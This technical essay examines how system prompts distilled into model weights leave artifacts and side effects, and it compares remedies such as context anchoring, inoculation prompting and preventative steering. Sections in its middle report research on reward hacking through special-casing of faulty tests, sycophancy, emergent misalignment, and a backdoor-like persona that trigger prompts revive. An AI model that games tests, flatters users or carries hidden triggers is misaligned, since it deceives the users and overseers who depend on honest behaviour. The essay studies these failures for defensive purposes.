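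Swapping hidden contexts between questions shows whether each context helps only with its own question. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) compares teachers that have the right solution, a solution to another problem, or none. If a teacher does just as well with another problem's solution, the benefit probably comes from something general enough for a student to learn, but if the teacher needs the right solution, the student will probably have to guess without it.

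To find out whether a student has learned more than the manner, a developer has to measure the behaviour against whatever it is supposed to depend on. For uncertainty, that means comparing how often the model hedges when it is wrong and when it is right. Before any training, Gemma 4 E2B hedged on 9.5% of its wrong answers about cooking and 8.6% of its right ones, so its hedging was almost no help in telling them apart. If training raised both rates to 50%, the hedging would be just as uninformative. Counting hedges without checking the answers can be badly misleading. In one failed run described in *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation*, a flaw in a shortened form of reverse KL eventually made the model write "maybe" over and over, which would count as extreme caution.

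For self-correction, the equivalent measure is how many wrong answers become right, minus how many right answers become wrong. This can mislead if the first answer was correct but the scoring software couldn't read its format. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) gives a way to separate format repairs from real corrections. Comparing both models again with a higher token limit is a simpler precaution, and would have exposed the false gain on HumanEval.

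The final test should use new questions, preferably from a different source. Sadasivan trained a simple classifier to predict from Gemma's activations whether its answer to a cooking question was correct. The classifier scored 0.68 on held-out parts of the original question set, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.52 on 193 new questions. The new questions were evidently harder, since Gemma got 28% of them right compared with 58% of the originals, which may explain part of the drop. But a developer who wants a model to flag its uncertain answers needs a signal that works on hard questions too.

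## What traces of the prompt remain in the trained model?

Prompt artifacts, the unwanted traces of a prompt in the trained model, take five main forms:

| Artifact | Example with the uncertainty prompt | Methods that can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| References to absent text | "As instructed, I'll flag my uncertainty" | SFT and distillation |
| Stock phrases and formatting | The same caveat at the start of every answer | SFT and distillation |
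| Behaviour in the wrong place | Hedging about the capital of France | All three, especially a constant steering vector |
| Side effects of the contrast prompts | Longer answers, because the cautious prompt also lengthened them | Steering, and DPO on prompted and unprompted answers |
| Odd behaviour when the prompt returns | Hedging far more than the prompted teacher did | Distillation, and probably the others |

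A student that copies its teacher accurately can pick up the teacher's references and stock phrases. If the student hedges about France, it has usually copied the teacher badly. A fidelity test can't detect problems that appear when the prompt is restored, because it tests the student only without the prompt.

### References to a text that isn't there

Shenfeld and colleagues noticed these references in their self-distillation experiments, where the teacher's prompt included a worked answer or a passage of text. The student models sometimes began their responses with "Based on the text..." or "Following the example...", although the conversation contained no such text or example. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

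Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, describe a worse case. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, to match a teacher that could see the solution to each problem. In one answer, the student reached a result and then doubted it because "the reference solution says 'No'", although it had no reference solution. Mentions of a solution it could not see became steadily more common over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 20 and then declined.

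Their explanation starts from the compromise described earlier. When each problem has its own hidden solution, the student can at best match an average of its teachers, so the loss splits into two parts:

loss = KL(average teacher ‖ student) + I(next token; hidden solution)

I is the mutual information, which here measures how much the hidden solution reveals about the teacher's next token. Training can't reduce it. In the earlier example of three similar problems with the answers 4, 7 and 9, it is 0.98 nats. Yang and colleagues argue that this remainder keeps disturbing the weights after the student has learned what it can, and that the student gradually memorises links between questions and hidden solutions. The references became more frequent when training used only the teacher's most likely token, and rarer but still present when it used only the student's.

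A fixed system prompt has zero mutual information with the teacher's answers, so traces of the prompt shouldn't increase as training continues. But if the teacher writes "as instructed" in 3% of its answers, the developer still has to deal with those answers.

### Filters, instructions and masks

Stein, Huang and Goldstein (2026), in *GATES*, took three precautions when they trained a model to answer mathematics questions without the source document. They told the teacher not to mention the document, dropped questions containing words such as "passage", and excluded any teacher answer that referred to the document. They call these precautions essential but don't report what happens without them.

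Filtering by keyword can't catch an answer that depends on the document without naming it. *GATES* partly addresses this with a second filter, which keeps a question only if at least four of eight teacher answers agree. Without that filter, the trained model answered 72% of test questions correctly with the document and 54% without it. With the filter, the figures were 68% and 62%. The researchers think the unfiltered model had learned reasoning that relied on looking back at the document. But the test had only 50 questions, so the gain from 54% to 62% is a difference of four questions.

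Instructing the teacher seems to work well. *IdeaAnchor* (2026) found that answers always leaked the hidden reference text when the prompt had no safeguards. Five of six prompting strategies kept true leakage between 0% and 2%, and most of the remaining keyword matches were false alarms. In distillation, an instruction also has an advantage over a filter because it changes the teacher's probabilities as well as the answers the developer keeps.

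Searching for words such as "document" or "instructions" misses some leaks. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes customer-service models that had a hint in their prompt and confirmed operations they had never carried out. Of 130 answers that used no tool, 116 quoted an order number or price from the hint. For a system prompt, a better check is to look for names, figures and unusual phrases that appear in the prompt but not in the user's message.

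Shenfeld and colleagues masked the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss. This suppressed the unwanted openings without lowering accuracy, though they call it a heuristic. The mask can't suppress a reference to the prompt in the middle of an answer. It could also be a poor choice for the uncertainty prompt, since "I'm not sure" often comes first and the mask would remove words the student should learn. The evidence mask described earlier would keep unwanted phrases such as "as instructed", because it keeps the tokens that the prompt made more likely.

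A more elaborate remedy, from Wu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Tell*, limits the teacher to tokens that the model finds plausible without the hint. If p is the unhinted model's distribution and q the teacher's, the new teacher is

q′(v) ∝ q(v) if p(v) > 0.02, and 0 otherwise

With invented numbers for the film question, it works like this:

| Next word | Model without the prompt | Teacher | Restricted teacher |
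|---|---|---|---|
| "Bryan" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| "Possibly" | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| "As", leading to "As instructed" | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0 |

The researchers tried this on 197 mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B had failed 64 times each. The restriction cut the number of leaked phrases from 25 per answer to 0.02, but also cut the share of correct answers from 68.6% to 5.7%. Collecting enough good training answers therefore takes many more attempts.

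The restriction also removed explicit references to the hidden solution more thoroughly than it removed dependence on it. In the final training data, answers from four competing methods contained 22 to 39 leaked phrases each, compared with 0.015 for the restricted method. Overlap with the solution's wording was still 71% under the restricted method, compared with 78% to 80% for the three methods with a comparable figure. Some overlap is natural, because correct solutions resemble one another. For dispositions, the main drawback is that the restriction blocks anything the default model would almost never write. It could preserve hedges that the model already uses occasionally, but not a new name.

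### Habits that turn up in the wrong place

Stock phrases and formatting are harder to classify as faults, because the developer may have asked for them. Wang and colleagues distilled a safety prompt into two Llama models. The prompt requires a yes or no inside special tags, followed by an explanation. That format suits a test about offensive posts but would look strange in a reply to a request for a recipe. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the distilled models used the tags in ordinary conversation.

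Varying the prompt's wording should make the student less likely to repeat phrases that come from only one version. Suppose five versions of the uncertainty prompt each make the teacher repeat a different phrase in 20% of its answers. A student trained on an equal mixture would use each phrase in about 4% of answers, so no single phrase would stand out. But if all five versions produce the same phrase, mixing them doesn't make it less frequent.

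The same reasoning applies to the contrast prompts behind a steering vector, whose side effects remain after the subtraction. Suppose that an activation had three numbers, which track hedging, length and formality:

| Contrast | Hedging | Length | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure assistant against confident assistant | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Careful scientist against bold salesman | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Hesitant friend against self-assured colleague | 2 | 1 | −3 |
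| Average | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Averaging the three contrasts removes the formality, which came from the particular characters, but keeps the length effect, because hedged answers were longer in all three. To remove the length effect too, the developer could ask for the same length on both sides of each contrast or compare only answers of similar length. DPO can also train the model to write longer answers when the preferred answers are consistently longer than the rejected ones.

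A constant steering vector will add hedges where none belong, even with better contrast prompts. Preventing this requires either a coefficient that changes with the token or a student trained on questions whose answers the prompt doesn't change.

The other remedies work differently for each method:

| Remedy | SFT | Distillation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the answers | Removes the phrase from the training text | Weaker, because the teacher's probabilities may still favour the phrase | Keeps bad answers out of the average |
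| Mask tokens | Stops training on the masked words | Stops training on the probabilities at those positions | Leaves their activations out of the average |
| Vary the wording | Dilutes phrases tied to one version | Dilutes them too | Cancels side effects tied to one version |
| Match the contrast prompts | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Removes side effects that all versions share |

The steering column is an inference from how the vector is made, since none of these studies tests the remedies on vectors.

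### When the prompt comes back

After distillation, a developer might restore an instruction to the prompt, as Anthropic did with its list of words to avoid, or a customer might paste in a similar one. Wang and colleagues found that repeating an instruction the student has already absorbed often does harm, though it seems that it should have no effect.

Researchers tested 14 combinations of model and task after on-policy distillation. Eight used medical or safety system prompts, four used advice for simple grid games, and two used general guidance on solving mathematics problems. In 8 of the 14, putting this context back in the prompt lowered the accuracy of the distilled model, or student. They also measured harm, which is the share of the questions the student answered correctly without the context that it got wrong with the context.

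The clearest case among the system prompts is Llama-3.2-3B on medical questions. After training, the student scored 74.8% without the prompt and 65.3% with it. For every 100 questions, adding the prompt back made about 12 correct answers wrong and about 2 wrong answers correct.

Of the eight drops, three in the games were 11 to 18 points, but four others were about two points or less, and each result comes from a single training run. Harm is harder to interpret in the games because the model chose its moves with some randomness and played each board once per condition, so some wins would have become losses on a second attempt anyway. The medical and safety tests had no such randomness, and their harm rates ranged from 3.7% to 15.7%.

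This happens because on-policy distillation compares the prompted teacher only with the student's distribution without the prompt, p(· | x; θ). The student's distribution with the prompt, p(· | c, x; θ), depends on the same weights, so every update that improves the student without the prompt also changes how it responds to the prompt. The loss doesn't include this second distribution, so it doesn't penalise the change.

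Using the original prompt with the trained model could plausibly apply a disposition twice. If training builds the prompt's effect into the weights and the prompt also keeps its old effect, the student in the film example would hedge 98% of the time instead of 70%, the same exaggeration as DPO gives with β = 0.5. A steering vector used with the original prompt could overshoot in the same way, but the developer can switch the vector off. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy, so their results don't show whether dispositions are exaggerated in this way.

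Their remedy, No-Context Anchoring, adds a second term to the ordinary loss. With T for the prompted teacher's distribution, the total is

KL( p(· | x; θ) ‖ T ) + β KL( sg[p(· | x; θ)] ‖ p(· | c, x; θ) )

The new term penalises the student for answering differently when the prompt is present. Here sg, for "stop-gradient", means that the software treats the distribution inside it as fixed, so the term pulls the prompted answers towards the unprompted ones and not the reverse. They usually set β to 0.5. The term requires one more pass through the model at each step, on text the student has already written.

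If the student hedges 70% of the time without the prompt and 98% with it, the new KL is 0.58 nats. On average, the prompt can change the probability of any outcome by at most √(KL/2), so a KL of 0.02 limits the average change to 10 percentage points.

Here are six of the 14 results, in percentages. The last two rows have a 4-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student:

| Task and student | Ordinary: no context | Ordinary: context restored | Ordinary: harm | Anchored: no context | Anchored: context restored | Anchored: harm |
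|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 74.8 | 65.3 | 15.7 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 1.6 |
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 77.1 | 75.0 | 10.8 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 4.0 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.9 | 63.8 | 11.8 | 62.5 | 61.8 | 7.6 |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 73.8 | 77.5 | 4.8 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 2.0 |
| Sokoban (pushing a box), Qwen3-1.7B | 51.0 | 32.8 | 35.7 | 52.6 | 53.6 | 2.4 |
| FrozenLake (avoiding holes), Qwen3-1.7B | 73.4 | 86.5 | 5.6 | 74.5 | 70.1 | 13.3 |

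Anchoring reduced harm in 12 of the 14 combinations, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 points. Three of the games account for about two thirds of the total reduction, and the median reduction was closer to 4 points. The average for the eight system-prompt combinations was 4.9 points. Accuracy without the prompt also usually rose slightly.

The method works less well when the student still benefits from the prompt. On FrozenLake, restoring the advice raised the ordinary student's win rate by 13 points. Anchoring removed that benefit and also raised harm, as the last column shows.

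The extra term's effect depends on how it is implemented. On the medical questions with Llama-3.1-8B, reversing the KL eventually made the student worse than ordinary distillation did, and removing the stop-gradient lost most of the benefit. Training the student to match the teacher both with and without the prompt seems the natural solution, but accuracy with the prompt dropped to about 66% early in training before slowly recovering.

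Anchoring may have a drawback that these tests don't measure. In 16 Sokoban games, the anchored model's activations were almost identical with and without the advice, with a cosine similarity of about 0.997 or more at every layer. If training has made a model unresponsive to its old prompt, the model might also be unresponsive to an edited version. That would be a problem for a developer who later wants to edit the prompt to get slightly less hedging.

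### Does a readable prompt make the weight change readable?

With distillation, the developer can keep the text that produced each weight change, a record that most training doesn't provide. Instead of using reinforcement learning for some tasks, a developer could search for written advice that improves the model's performance, have someone read it and remove anything objectionable, and then distil it. A long series of such updates would leave a plain-language history of the changes, whereas one can't tell from a reward score which habits led to it.

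The argument is strongest when the teacher is a frozen copy of the student, because the prompt is then the only difference between them at the start of training, and a secret preference can't come from anywhere else. Even in the experiments with numbers and cats, an auditor would have seen the cats by reading the teacher's prompt, though the training data showed only numbers.

This assurance doesn't hold when the teacher has different weights. *Imprinting* (2026) examines the risk with teachers that either accept or avoid harmful requests. Its students train only on the teachers' correct answers to science and mathematics questions. This data contains no harmful requests or refusals, and an auditor couldn't tell from reading it which teacher wrote the answers.

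Even with identical weights, knowing a prompt's text doesn't mean knowing its effects. Nothing in the medical prompt suggests that distilling it would lower Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on safety questions, or that restoring it would turn correct answers into wrong ones. The wording can also be almost uninformative. For Qwen3-8B, an automatic search chose "You are a helpful assistant." as the medical prompt. After ordinary distillation of that sentence, the model's accuracy without the prompt went from 71.2% to 69.3%. The change is small enough to be chance, and a reader can't tell from the prompt's wording whether it is.

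The student may not even learn from the text's content. Radevski and colleagues got similar results from correct and incorrect solutions, and *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites work in which the solution to a different problem did as well or better. An auditor reading those solutions would have expected the model to learn their mathematics, including the mistakes.

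The text is therefore a good record of what the developer intended and a useful guide to what to test. To audit the result, the developer can split the change in any behaviour into two parts:

student − original = (prompted original − original) + (student − prompted original)

The difference between the original model and the student has two parts. One is the prompt's own effect, which the developer can measure before training, and the other is what training added or lost. Suppose the original model hedges on 2% of easy questions, the original with the prompt on 5%, and the student on 20%. The prompt accounts for 3 points of the increase and training for the other 15. Testing the prompt before training would have revealed only the 3 points, and reading the prompt might not have revealed even those.

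## How does the prompt shown during training decide what becomes default?

When a developer trains a student model on answers generated with a system prompt, deleting that prompt from the training data matters as much as collecting the answers. A trait in the answers tends to become the default if the training prompt doesn't account for it, and to stay tied to the prompt if the prompt asks for it.

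In the film example, SFT on the teacher's answers with the prompt deleted pushes the student's raw score for hedging up by 0.6 on average. If the developer leaves the prompt in the training examples, the student already hedges as often as the teacher, with probability 0.7, because it starts as a copy of the teacher. The average push is then 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, so training on the same answers teaches the student nothing about hedging.

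The pattern also applies to faults in the training answers:

| Trait in the training answers | Prompt shown in training | Likely effect on the default |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | None | More hedging |
| Hedging | Asks for hedging | Little change |
| Flattery, which the developer doesn't want | None | More flattery |
| Flattery, which the developer doesn't want | Asks for flattery | Less flattery than in the row above |

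### Honest answers that taught cheating

A prompt can pass on a trait even when the training answers were chosen because they don't show it. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one listed test case was wrong. The model could pass every test only by writing code that treated the wrong case as an exception, a kind of cheating called reward hacking.

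The system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and the model cheated in 28% of its answers. The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, removed any remaining cheats and inspected the data by hand. They fine-tuned the model on the resulting 146 answers, once with that system prompt and once without it.

On new problems of the same kind, the model trained with the prompt cheated less than before. The model trained without it cheated significantly more, even though it had learned only from honest answers.

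The filter had judged only the final code. GPT-4o-mini writes out its reasoning before the code in this task, and the prompt had changed the reasoning too. Half of the reasoning traces in the training data mentioned the test cases, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. In one example, the model considered building in a workaround for the wrong tests and then decided to write the correct logic.

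The researchers suggest that the student may have learned to reason about passing tests, which led it to cheat, or that it may have picked up a hidden trace of the prompt, as in subliminal learning. To test these explanations, they trained other OpenAI models on the same answers, since hidden traces seldom pass between different models. In every model, training without the prompt still produced more cheating than training with it, so the visible reasoning probably matters. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had generated the answers, so a hidden trace may also contribute.

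Cheating didn't rise in every model, however. It rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with. Some invented numbers show how the same data could do both:

| Model | Considers cheating | Cheats after considering it | Cheats overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly honest model, before training | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| Frequent cheat, before training | 60% | 40% | 24% |
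| Either model, after training | 37.5% | 20% | 7.5% |

Training on the answers teaches a model to consider cheating at the rate found in the data and to decide against it. The first effect is stronger in a model that rarely considered cheating before training, and the second is stronger in a model that often did.

Azarbal and colleagues also report that training on honest answers without the prompt produced nearly as much cheating as training on dishonest answers with it. This is less alarming than it sounds because the prompt asked for cheating, which should have limited how much of it became default.

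The experiment covers only one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers didn't test training on the code alone, which would have shown how much the reasoning contributed. But the experiment does show a weakness in the usual method of generating responses with a prompt, filtering them, and deleting the prompt before training. If a prompt warns the model about manipulative users, for example, a developer could keep only the polite answers and still train a suspicious student model, because the reasoning before those answers was suspicious.

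### Asking for the fault during training

Inoculation prompting uses the same pattern to keep a trait out of the default. The developer puts an instruction asking for the unwanted trait in the training examples, then removes the instruction when the model goes into use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced the technique in separate papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

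In one experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems, with half of the answers in Spanish and half in French. After this ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered unrelated questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. The researchers then added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish examples, left the French ones unchanged, and trained a new model. Tested without that instruction, it reliably answered in French and never in Spanish. Adding an instruction to the French examples instead had the opposite result.

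Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. Suppose a model writes Spanish with probability 0.01 by default and 0.99 when told to. Training on a Spanish answer pushes the raw score for Spanish up by 0.99 without the instruction and by only 0.01 with it.

The technique can also separate traits that appear in the same answer. When every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, inoculating against Spanish produced a model that wrote in English and still often used capitals. It used capitals less often than a model given ordinary training, though, so the instruction also weakened the trait the researchers wanted to keep.

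Wichers and colleagues tried four more practical problems, including cheating on tests and sycophancy. For sycophancy, they trained Gemma 2B on conversations in which the user proposed a correct answer to a mathematics problem and the model praised it. Because the user was always right, the model learned to agree with wrong answers too. Most instructions that told the model the user was correct reduced this habit, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the trained task. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" instead of "Behave".

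A developer can partly predict which instructions will inoculate a model by trying them on it before training. Across four tests, the correlation between how strongly an instruction brought out the fault and how well it inoculated the model ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. But a developer relying on this check would have rejected some useful instructions. The base version of Qwen 2, which had no training in following instructions, never cheated when told to, yet the same instructions still inoculated it.

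Anthropic has used the technique in production. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company found it cut emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% during reinforcement learning. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that follows from training on a narrow fault, such as insecure code.

### Is it only the change of prompt?

A sceptic could argue that these results don't depend on what the instruction means. If every training example contains the same sentence, a model can learn to show the trained behaviour only when that sentence is present. Any fixed sentence would have this effect, called conditionalisation, and the behaviour would seem to disappear in a test without it. Conditionalisation would suppress wanted traits along with unwanted ones.

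Controls in both of the original papers suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code with a placebo prompt that closely resembled an effective one but didn't mention faulty code. The placebo didn't prevent emergent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues tried irrelevant instructions, such as one not to write any C#, and these did much worse than instructions to cheat.

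Later experiments gave the objection more support. Across seven setups, researchers trained models with irrelevant sentences in the prompt, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus, and found that some of these sentences also suppressed traits. When the training answers were in French and playful, an instruction to be playful suppressed the French as well. The researchers then reworded the instruction in thousands of ways so that the model couldn't rely on a fixed phrase. Most of the French returned, but playfulness rose only slightly.

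That result suggests that the fixed phrase had suppressed French and the instruction's meaning had suppressed playfulness. Results in other setups were less clear-cut. When the model was trained on insecure code, rewording the prompt removed all protection against emergent misalignment. When it was trained to answer in Spanish and capitals, irrelevant sentences made both traits generalise better. Each result came from a single training run.

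Conditionalisation therefore seems to explain part of inoculation's effect, though how much varies from case to case. The researchers who raised the objection accept that when inoculation works, the instruction's meaning is the main reason. The two explanations may also overlap, since a relevant instruction could be an easier condition for the model to learn.

### The trait can come back

If inoculation ties a trait to a prompt, a similar prompt might bring the trait back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested this by training GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched details of Adolf Hitler's life, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The questions for the 90 answers shared an unusual format. When asked its name in that format, the trained model said "Hitler" 31% of the time.

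The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, four never gave the name and three gave it at most 1% of the time. Inoculation failed in one model, which they excluded from the remaining tests. When they restored the instruction, the other models gave the name almost every time, far more often than the model without inoculation did.

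Other prompts also worked as triggers. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced the name in up to 90% of answers from some models and none from others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought it back at a substantial rate. A second inoculation instruction, about well-known people of the 20th century, suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts revived it. The risk that other prompts will trigger the persona evidently depends on how the inoculation instruction is worded.

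*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) finds that negating the inoculation prompt often fails to switch the behaviour off. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the similarity between the model's activations under a new prompt and under the training prompt best predicted how strongly the new prompt triggered the behaviour. Similarity in wording was a weaker predictor.

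Training a model on its own answers reduces the problem in some cases. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B write wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set with the prompt in place. When they restored the prompt and asked unrelated questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own text and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. This fits the earlier calculation, because a model assigns higher probability to its own prompted answers than to another model's. In a similar experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 benefited from training on its own answers, but Qwen3-32B did not.

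### Preventative steering

A steering vector can replace the inoculation prompt. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed this in *Persona Vectors* and called it preventative steering. The developer adds the unwanted trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. If the training answers are sycophantic, for example, adding a sycophancy vector makes the model sycophantic during training, so the weights don't have to change to produce that behavior.

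In the simplest case, fitting the training answers requires a shift t in the activations. If the software adds αv, the weights need to supply only

w = t − αv

and w is what remains when the software stops adding the vector. If t is (2, 1) and v is also (2, 1), a coefficient of 1 leaves nothing behind, and 0.5 leaves half of the trait. A coefficient of −1 leaves (4, 2), twice the original shift. Subtracting the vector of a wanted trait during training could therefore make the student learn more of it. Researchers have increased the use of a chosen language this way, as well as sycophancy, but failed to increase emergent misalignment in a model trained on obvious lies.

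Real training is less exact. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on answers that were sycophantic or contained invented facts. Without steering, trait scores rose from between 4% and 34% to between 89% and 100%. These are the scores after training with the vector at a coefficient of 3:

| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
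|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

The vector prevented much of the sycophancy in Llama but hardly any of the hallucination. Chen and Arditi had recommended the method in a follow-up because it preserves general knowledge, and Tang and colleagues confirm that MMLU scores barely moved.

Refusals changed much more. With the hallucination data, the share of attacks that got a harmful answer from Llama fell from 61% without the vector to 22% with it. Most of this drop probably came from repairing damage that fine-tuning on that data seems to have done to the model's refusals. With the sycophancy data, the share rose slightly, from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from one training run.

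In 2026, researchers compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting on Wichers and colleagues' sycophancy task. Steering left Gemma 2B less sycophantic without reducing its accuracy. Restoring the inoculation prompt also increased sycophancy less in the steered model than in the inoculated one. A steering vector extracted from prompts suited to the task suppressed sycophancy almost completely, but one extracted from more general prompts did worse than inoculation.

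Riché and colleagues compared inoculation prompting with preventative steering in nine setups. Neither was clearly better on average, and the uncertainty was large. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in three setups where a prompt couldn't bring out the trait, such as hate speech that the model refused to write. Preventative steering worked in two of those three. Their own method, which replaces the steering vector with a temporary LoRA trained to show the trait, worked in all three and left fewer unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting.

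### Choosing the two prompts together

To make a disposition the default, a developer has to choose training prompts based on those the model will see in use. If every example has an empty system prompt, the student may hedge less when a customer adds one. The love of wolves in the students described earlier depended on a single word, "Qwen", in their default prompt. Training with many of the system prompts expected in deployment, including none at all, should help, as long as none of them asks for hedging.

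Inoculation can then deal with faults in the same answers. If the uncertainty prompt also made the teacher long-winded, the developer could add "Write at length" to the training examples. This use is fairly safe because a model that becomes long-winded when asked for length does little harm, whereas inoculating with a prompt that asks for dangerous advice leaves a more harmful trigger.

Developers can also make the trigger narrower. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) uses the inoculation prompt only on examples that contain both wanted and unwanted traits. Clean examples get neutral prompts, unrelated statements or negations of the inoculation prompt, which should teach the model that these are not triggers. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that, in one test, this approach preserved the wanted trait but still left a trigger. Replacing the English label for the unwanted trait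 with a newly learned token kept the trigger's success rate at or below 6% in every model.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a repair for a model that already has a trigger. The developer collects the good answers the model gives without the inoculation prompt, then trains it to give the same answers when the prompt is present. To find out whether a model needs this repair, the developer has to test it with the training prompt, close variations of that prompt, its opposite, and the prompts customers are likely to use.

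## What else does the model lose, and does the behaviour last?

Training a prompt into the weights can damage abilities the prompt doesn't cover. Earlier sections described weaker instruction following after SFT, repetition under strong steering, and lower benchmark scores in some persona-trained models. Most of those tests used short answers, so they would miss damage that appears only when a model reasons for tens of thousands of tokens.

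### Damage to long reasoning

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found such damage in five models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The teacher was a frozen copy of the student with the worked solution to each mathematics problem in its prompt. The student trained on its own reasoning, cut off at 4,096 tokens. The researchers then tested it on 90 competition problems, with 16 attempts at each and a limit of 38,912 tokens:

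| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% | 5% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% | 1% |

With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better. They fell behind at the longest limits because they wrote shorter answers, while the originals benefited from the extra tokens. A developer who tested only with a short limit could wrongly conclude that training had improved the model.

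The cut-off in training doesn't explain the loss by itself. With the same cut-off, a larger teacher that hadn't seen the solutions raised the accuracy of the student, Qwen3-1.7B, from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the researchers gave that teacher the solutions, the student's accuracy fell to 35.0%. Showing the teacher only the final answer hurt the student's accuracy less than showing it the full solution.

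Kaur and colleagues suggest that the student loses its habit of reconsidering. Long reasoning has many forks, where several continuations are plausible, and words such as "wait", "but" and "maybe" often mark them. A teacher given the solution has little need to reconsider. The researchers counted a position as a fork if the teacher's most likely token had a probability below 0.25. With the solution in the prompt, the median share of positions that were forks in Qwen3-4B's reasoning fell from about 8.3% to 3.5%. In one piece of reasoning that reached the right answer, the teacher with the solution gave the word "but" a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did.

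Students trained by the informed teacher also wrote "wait" less often. Qwen3-1.7B wrote it 3.85 times per 1,000 tokens before training, 3.79 times after learning from the uninformed larger teacher, and 2.54 times after learning from the informed one. This is consistent with fewer forks causing the lower accuracy, but doesn't prove it.

A system prompt that asks for candour or sarcasm doesn't reveal the answer, so the teacher still has to work it out. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that distilling a behavioural prompt will harm reasoning. But a prompt can discourage reconsideration in other ways, for example by asking for brief, decisive answers, and the student would then learn to be hasty on every subject. A prompt about uncertainty might instead make the model reconsider too much. A developer can check for both problems before training by comparing how likely the model is to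 write words such as "wait" with and without the prompt.

Another precaution is to train on answers without long reasoning. When Kaur and colleagues turned reasoning off for training and back on for the test, Qwen3-4B kept its accuracy, scoring 59.0%, compared with 53.2% when reasoning was on for both. The developer would still have to check that a disposition learned from direct answers also appears after long reasoning.

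### Learning more or forgetting less

In *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) carried out 1,200 training runs to find out which choices affect what a student learns and forgets. They varied whose text the student trained on, the direction of the KL divergence, and how quickly the teacher followed the student. They measured acquisition as the gain in accuracy on the new task, and retention as the average change on five general benchmarks.

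The students were Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral 3 3B. Three of the five tasks were ordinary, such as using software tools. The other two contradicted what the models already knew. One used base-nine arithmetic with the base left unstated, and the other rotated the compass by 90 degrees.

After each training step, the software updates the teacher's weights θ_T from the student's weights θ:

θ_T ← (1 − α) θ_T + α θ

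With α = 0, the teacher is frozen. The original model's share of the teacher falls to about half after 34 steps with α = 0.02, or after three steps with α = 0.25. A teacher that is updated has the hidden context as well as what the student has learned, so its targets can improve. But it also takes on the student's mistakes, which the student is then trained to repeat.

Acquisition rose with α up to a point and then fell. For Qwen, a frozen teacher was nearly the best choice on tool use and chemistry, but most of the gains on base-nine arithmetic and the two spatial tasks required a moving teacher. At α = 0.25, Qwen was no more accurate on any task than it had been before training. These results help explain why earlier studies disagreed about moving teachers. When Ye and colleagues found that a moving teacher made training diverge, theirs copied the student completely at every step, which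 is α = 1.

The best KL direction depended on the model. On base-nine arithmetic, Qwen's baseline used a frozen teacher and reverse KL. Tuning α from there raised its accuracy by 42.0 points and lowered its general ability by 0.6 points. Switching to forward KL instead of tuning α raised accuracy by only 5.8 points and lowered general ability by 1.9. Ministral, with the best α for each direction, scored 11.5 points higher with forward KL than with reverse KL and forgot no more. So developers can't assume that reverse KL always protects old abilities.

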